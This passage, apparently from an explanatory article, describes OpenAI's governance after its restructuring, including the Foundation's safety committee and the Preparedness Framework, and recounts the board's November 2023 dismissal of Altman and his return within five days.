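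The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for allowing the change. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is stricter than Anthropic's duty. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own rules would allow the release.

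Day-to-day decisions start with a group of OpenAI staff, who assess the risk of a new model and recommend safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, and the committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI didn't mention the committee when it announced the August pause, and there is no publicly known case of the committee stopping a release against the leaders' wishes.

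OpenAI's earlier board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Many employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

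The episode tested whether directors with no shares could overrule the people who ran the business, though it wasn't a direct contest between safety and profit. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had the legal authority to act, but they couldn't make their decision last once the employees and the main supplier of compute opposed it.
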